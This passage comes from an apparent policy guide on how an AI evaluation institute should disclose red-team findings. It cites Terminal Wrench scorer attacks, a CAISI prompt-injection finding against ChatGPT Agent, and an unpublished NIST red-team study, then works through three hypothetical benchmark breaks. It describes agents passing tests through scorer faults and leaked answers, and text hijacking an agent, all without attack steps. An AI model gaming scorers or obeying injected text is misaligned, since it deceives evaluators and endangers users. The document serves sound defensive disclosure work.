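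Zhong and colleagues released their successful attacks as a collection, Terminal Wrench, and committed to releasing repaired scorers for Terminal-Bench and KernelBench. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend this approach of giving defenders tools when disclosing vulnerabilities. But 238 of the 323 tasks in Terminal Wrench come from another benchmark, SETA, for which the paper announces no repaired scorers. SETA's maintainers can read the attacks but still have to write the repairs, and anyone who trains or tests a model on those tasks can read the attacks too.

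OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is the best example of a public description that doesn't give attackers enough detail to repeat the attack. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its user. OpenAI writes that an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack combined ordinary software flaws with text that hijacks the agent, and it worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day and published its account in September. Readers learn the kind of flaw, the possible harm and the success rate, which they need to judge how serious the flaws were.

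CAISI at first believed that attackers could not use the flaws, but changed its mind after finding a way to combine them. A sponsor that classifies a break as harmless should therefore reassess it after finding another.

The exercise by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) shows the risk of letting an organisation withhold findings without giving a reason. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems, including Meta's Llama, and found 139 new ways around their safeguards. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* relays a WIRED report that the government withheld the finished study to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. WIRED's sources were mostly anonymous, and NIST declined to comment. One participant suspected political resistance to work on diversity, while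 another theory is that the government's priorities had moved towards weapons of mass destruction.

There may have been good reasons to withhold some of the 139 methods. But the researchers were also testing NIST's framework for assessing such risks, and some of its categories reportedly proved too vague to use. Publishing that finding about the evaluation would not have helped an attacker, and it could have benefited everyone who used the framework in the meantime. Because the results were not published, other researchers also could not check whether 139 was a fair count.

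Apollo Research puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to lower a project's secrecy level. This rule suits attack methods and test content, because the organisation can publish them later but can't make them secret again. It works poorly for disclosing that an existing result is wrong, because the sponsor benefits from keeping quiet and outsiders don't know what to ask for. The institute should therefore require a reason for publishing methods and test content, and for withholding a flaw's existence or effect.

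### Six questions, in order

The institute can ask the same questions about each accepted break. The order of the questions matters because people who rely on a wrong result shouldn't have to wait while specialists argue about attackers.

1. Who relies on the wrong result? If the flaw could change a decision now in force, the institute tells the people responsible the same day and the public within a week. If nobody relies on the result, the notice can wait for the next two answers.
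2. Can it be fixed, and how soon? If the institute can finish a repair within its ten working days, the method stays private at least until then. If no repair is possible, it withdraws the affected tasks or qualifies the claim.
3. Who else has the flaw? The institute reports it privately to every maintainer it can identify, with a publication date. If there are too many to contact, an early public notice may be the only way to reach them.
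4. What would publication add for an attacker? The institute compares the draft with what a capable model or developer could already find in public code and papers. It removes any detail that helps an attacker more than it helps someone check or repair a protocol.
5. Would it spoil the test? The institute removes task text, answers and anything that would let a reader reconstruct them. An example from a retired or invented task can often make the same point.
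6. When will the decision be reviewed? Every restriction gets a date and a named person. The institute also reviews it early if somebody else publishes the flaw, a model exploits it, or the red team finds a related one.

The fourth question requires the most judgement. The attacker may be a tested model or its developer, but a prompt that makes an agent better at computer crime could also help criminals outside the evaluation. The panel that answers it should write down which of these attackers it has in mind, because a detail may help only some of them.

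A good reason to keep one part of a finding secret does not justify withholding the rest. If the method is dangerous, the institute can withhold it and publish the effect. The institute needs a separate reason to withhold the effect, for example that the number is so specific that it reveals which tasks are broken.

### Who decides and who can appeal

The two adjudicators who accepted the break are well placed to decide how to publish it because they are independent and already know the evidence. The safety officer advises them on misuse, and the head of evaluations says how long a repair will take. Neither has a vote, and communications staff take part only after the decision.

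The red team, the developer of the tested agent and any affected maintainer can appeal a decision. The outside specialist who settles disagreements under the charter rules on the appeal within five working days. While an appeal is pending, the institute keeps the method and the test content private. It still warns people who rely on a wrong result, so that a developer can't use appeals to delay an unwelcome correction.

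If the adjudicators miss a deadline, the existence and effect of the flaw become public automatically. This rule would have helped in a case like NIST's, because officials would have had to order a stop to publication instead of just leaving the report unpublished. A public institute may not be able to defy such an order, but outsiders will notice a missing report if the institute has announced its expected date. A contractual right for the red team to publish, if it has one, is a further safeguard.

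A sponsor can also commit itself to a finding without revealing it by publishing a hash, a short code calculated from the text of the finding. Changing a single letter of the text produces a different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the text. Anthropic publishes a hash for each software flaw that it has reported or plans to report, adds the status and severity once the maintainer knows about the flaw, and names the project when the deadline has passed. Anyone can then check that the published details match the hash. Withdrawn entries stay on the list, marked as withdrawn.

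The institute could publish a hash of every accepted break on the day the adjudicators accept it, which would make it hard to drop or soften one later. It should add a random string to each report before hashing it, because an outsider could otherwise guess the text of a short report and check the guess against the hash. The dates on Anthropic's list come from the company's own records, so the institute should also send its hashes to an outside body that can confirm when it received them. The hashes would not reveal a break that the institute never recorded.

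### The redaction statement

In their guide for future exercises, Feffer and colleagues ask who will have access to the reports and what justifies withholding or delaying details. The institute can answer both questions in its redaction statement, which should cover the following points.

| Item | What the statement says |
| --- | --- |
| Material | The kind of material removed and how much, such as nine pages of attack steps |
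| Request | Who asked for each removal |
| Reason | Misuse, test security, personal data or a trade secret |
| Effect | Whether the removal changes a conclusion or stops readers from checking one, and who judged this |
| Whole findings | How many accepted breaks the report leaves out completely |
| Full version | Who has read the report without redactions |
| Review | The date on which the institute will reconsider each removal |

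The number of missing findings deserves a separate line, because a reader can see a blacked-out paragraph but can't see a finding that the sponsor left out. A statement for the institute might read:

> At the safety officer's request, we removed nine pages that explain how to repeat two attacks. At the head of evaluations' request, we removed five pages of test tasks. Both adjudicators read the full report and judged that the conclusions stand, although readers cannot repeat the two attacks. We included every accepted break. We will review the removals on 1 March.

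The adjudicators should write the part of the statement that explains how a removal affects the conclusions, since the person who requested the removal has a reason to call it unimportant. If the removal does affect a conclusion, they should name it and explain how far readers can still rely on it. A notice that reads only "Some details have been removed for security" omits this information.

### Three findings from the 200-task case

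Suppose the red team reports three breaks. In the first, the script passes empty work on 50 tasks because of a fault in a scoring tool that five other institutes also use. No tested agent has submitted empty work. In the second, a competing elicitation team gets an agent to pass 84 tasks instead of 70, which reverses the recommendation not to add safeguards. In the third, the answers to 12 of the 200 tasks are on a public website, and an agent that passed 85 tasks overall passed nine of those 12.

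| Question | Empty work passes | Weak elicitation | Answers online |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who relies on the result? | Nobody yet at this institute; perhaps users of the other five institutes' scores | Officials, and people exposed to an agent without extra safeguards | Officials and the developer, who has added safeguards |
| Can it be fixed? | Yes, within days | The recommendation can change at once; the set-up needs more work | Not for models that have already seen the answers; the tasks need replacing |
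| Who else has it? | Five institutes | Others who tested the same model in a similar way | Anyone who uses the same tasks |
| What would publication add for an attacker? | The whole attack, because the description gives it away | Prompts and tools that could help criminals | The location of the answers |
| Would it spoil the test? | No | No, since the team developed its prompts on practice tasks | Yes, if the notice identifies the tasks |
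| Review | 30 days, or when all five have a repair | When the developer has added safeguards, and within 90 days | When the replacement tasks are ready |

For the empty-work flaw, the institute sends the full report to the other five institutes the same day. Its public notice has to leave out what the scorer accepts:

> A fault in a shared scoring tool could give undeserved passes on 50 of our 200 tasks. No agent we have tested benefited from it, and we will publish the details within 30 days.

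After the repair, the institute can say that the tool accepted empty submissions. If one of the five misses the deadline, the institute grants it no more than the single 14-day extension, because others can easily find a flaw this simple.

The elicitation finding needs the fastest correction, since the agent is in use without safeguards that it may need. The institute publishes the new count and recommendation as soon as the adjudicators accept the result:

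> We now recommend extra safeguards for this agent because it solved 84 of our 200 tasks, up from 70, with better prompts and tools and the same computing budget.

Vetted evaluators receive the prompts and tools so they can check the claim and improve their own tests. The developer may appeal against sharing them, for instance because they expose a trade secret, but the corrected recommendation stands during the appeal.

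The leaked answers leave the recommendation uncertain. Without the 12 tasks, the agent has 76 passes. That is fewer than 80, but it is 40.4% of the remaining 188 tasks, and the written rule doesn't say which comparison to use. Choosing one now would mean setting the threshold after seeing the result, so the institute suspends its recommendation and writes 12 new tasks:

> The answers to 12 of our 200 tasks were available online, and this agent passed nine of those, so we have suspended our recommendation until it has attempted 12 replacement tasks.

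The institute should also ask the developer to keep the safeguards until the new result is in, because removing them by mistake would probably do more harm than keeping them for a few more weeks. The institute does not name the website or the tasks while other evaluators still use the tasks. Once those evaluators have all replaced them, it can publish the 12 tasks in full so that readers can see what the agent may have copied.
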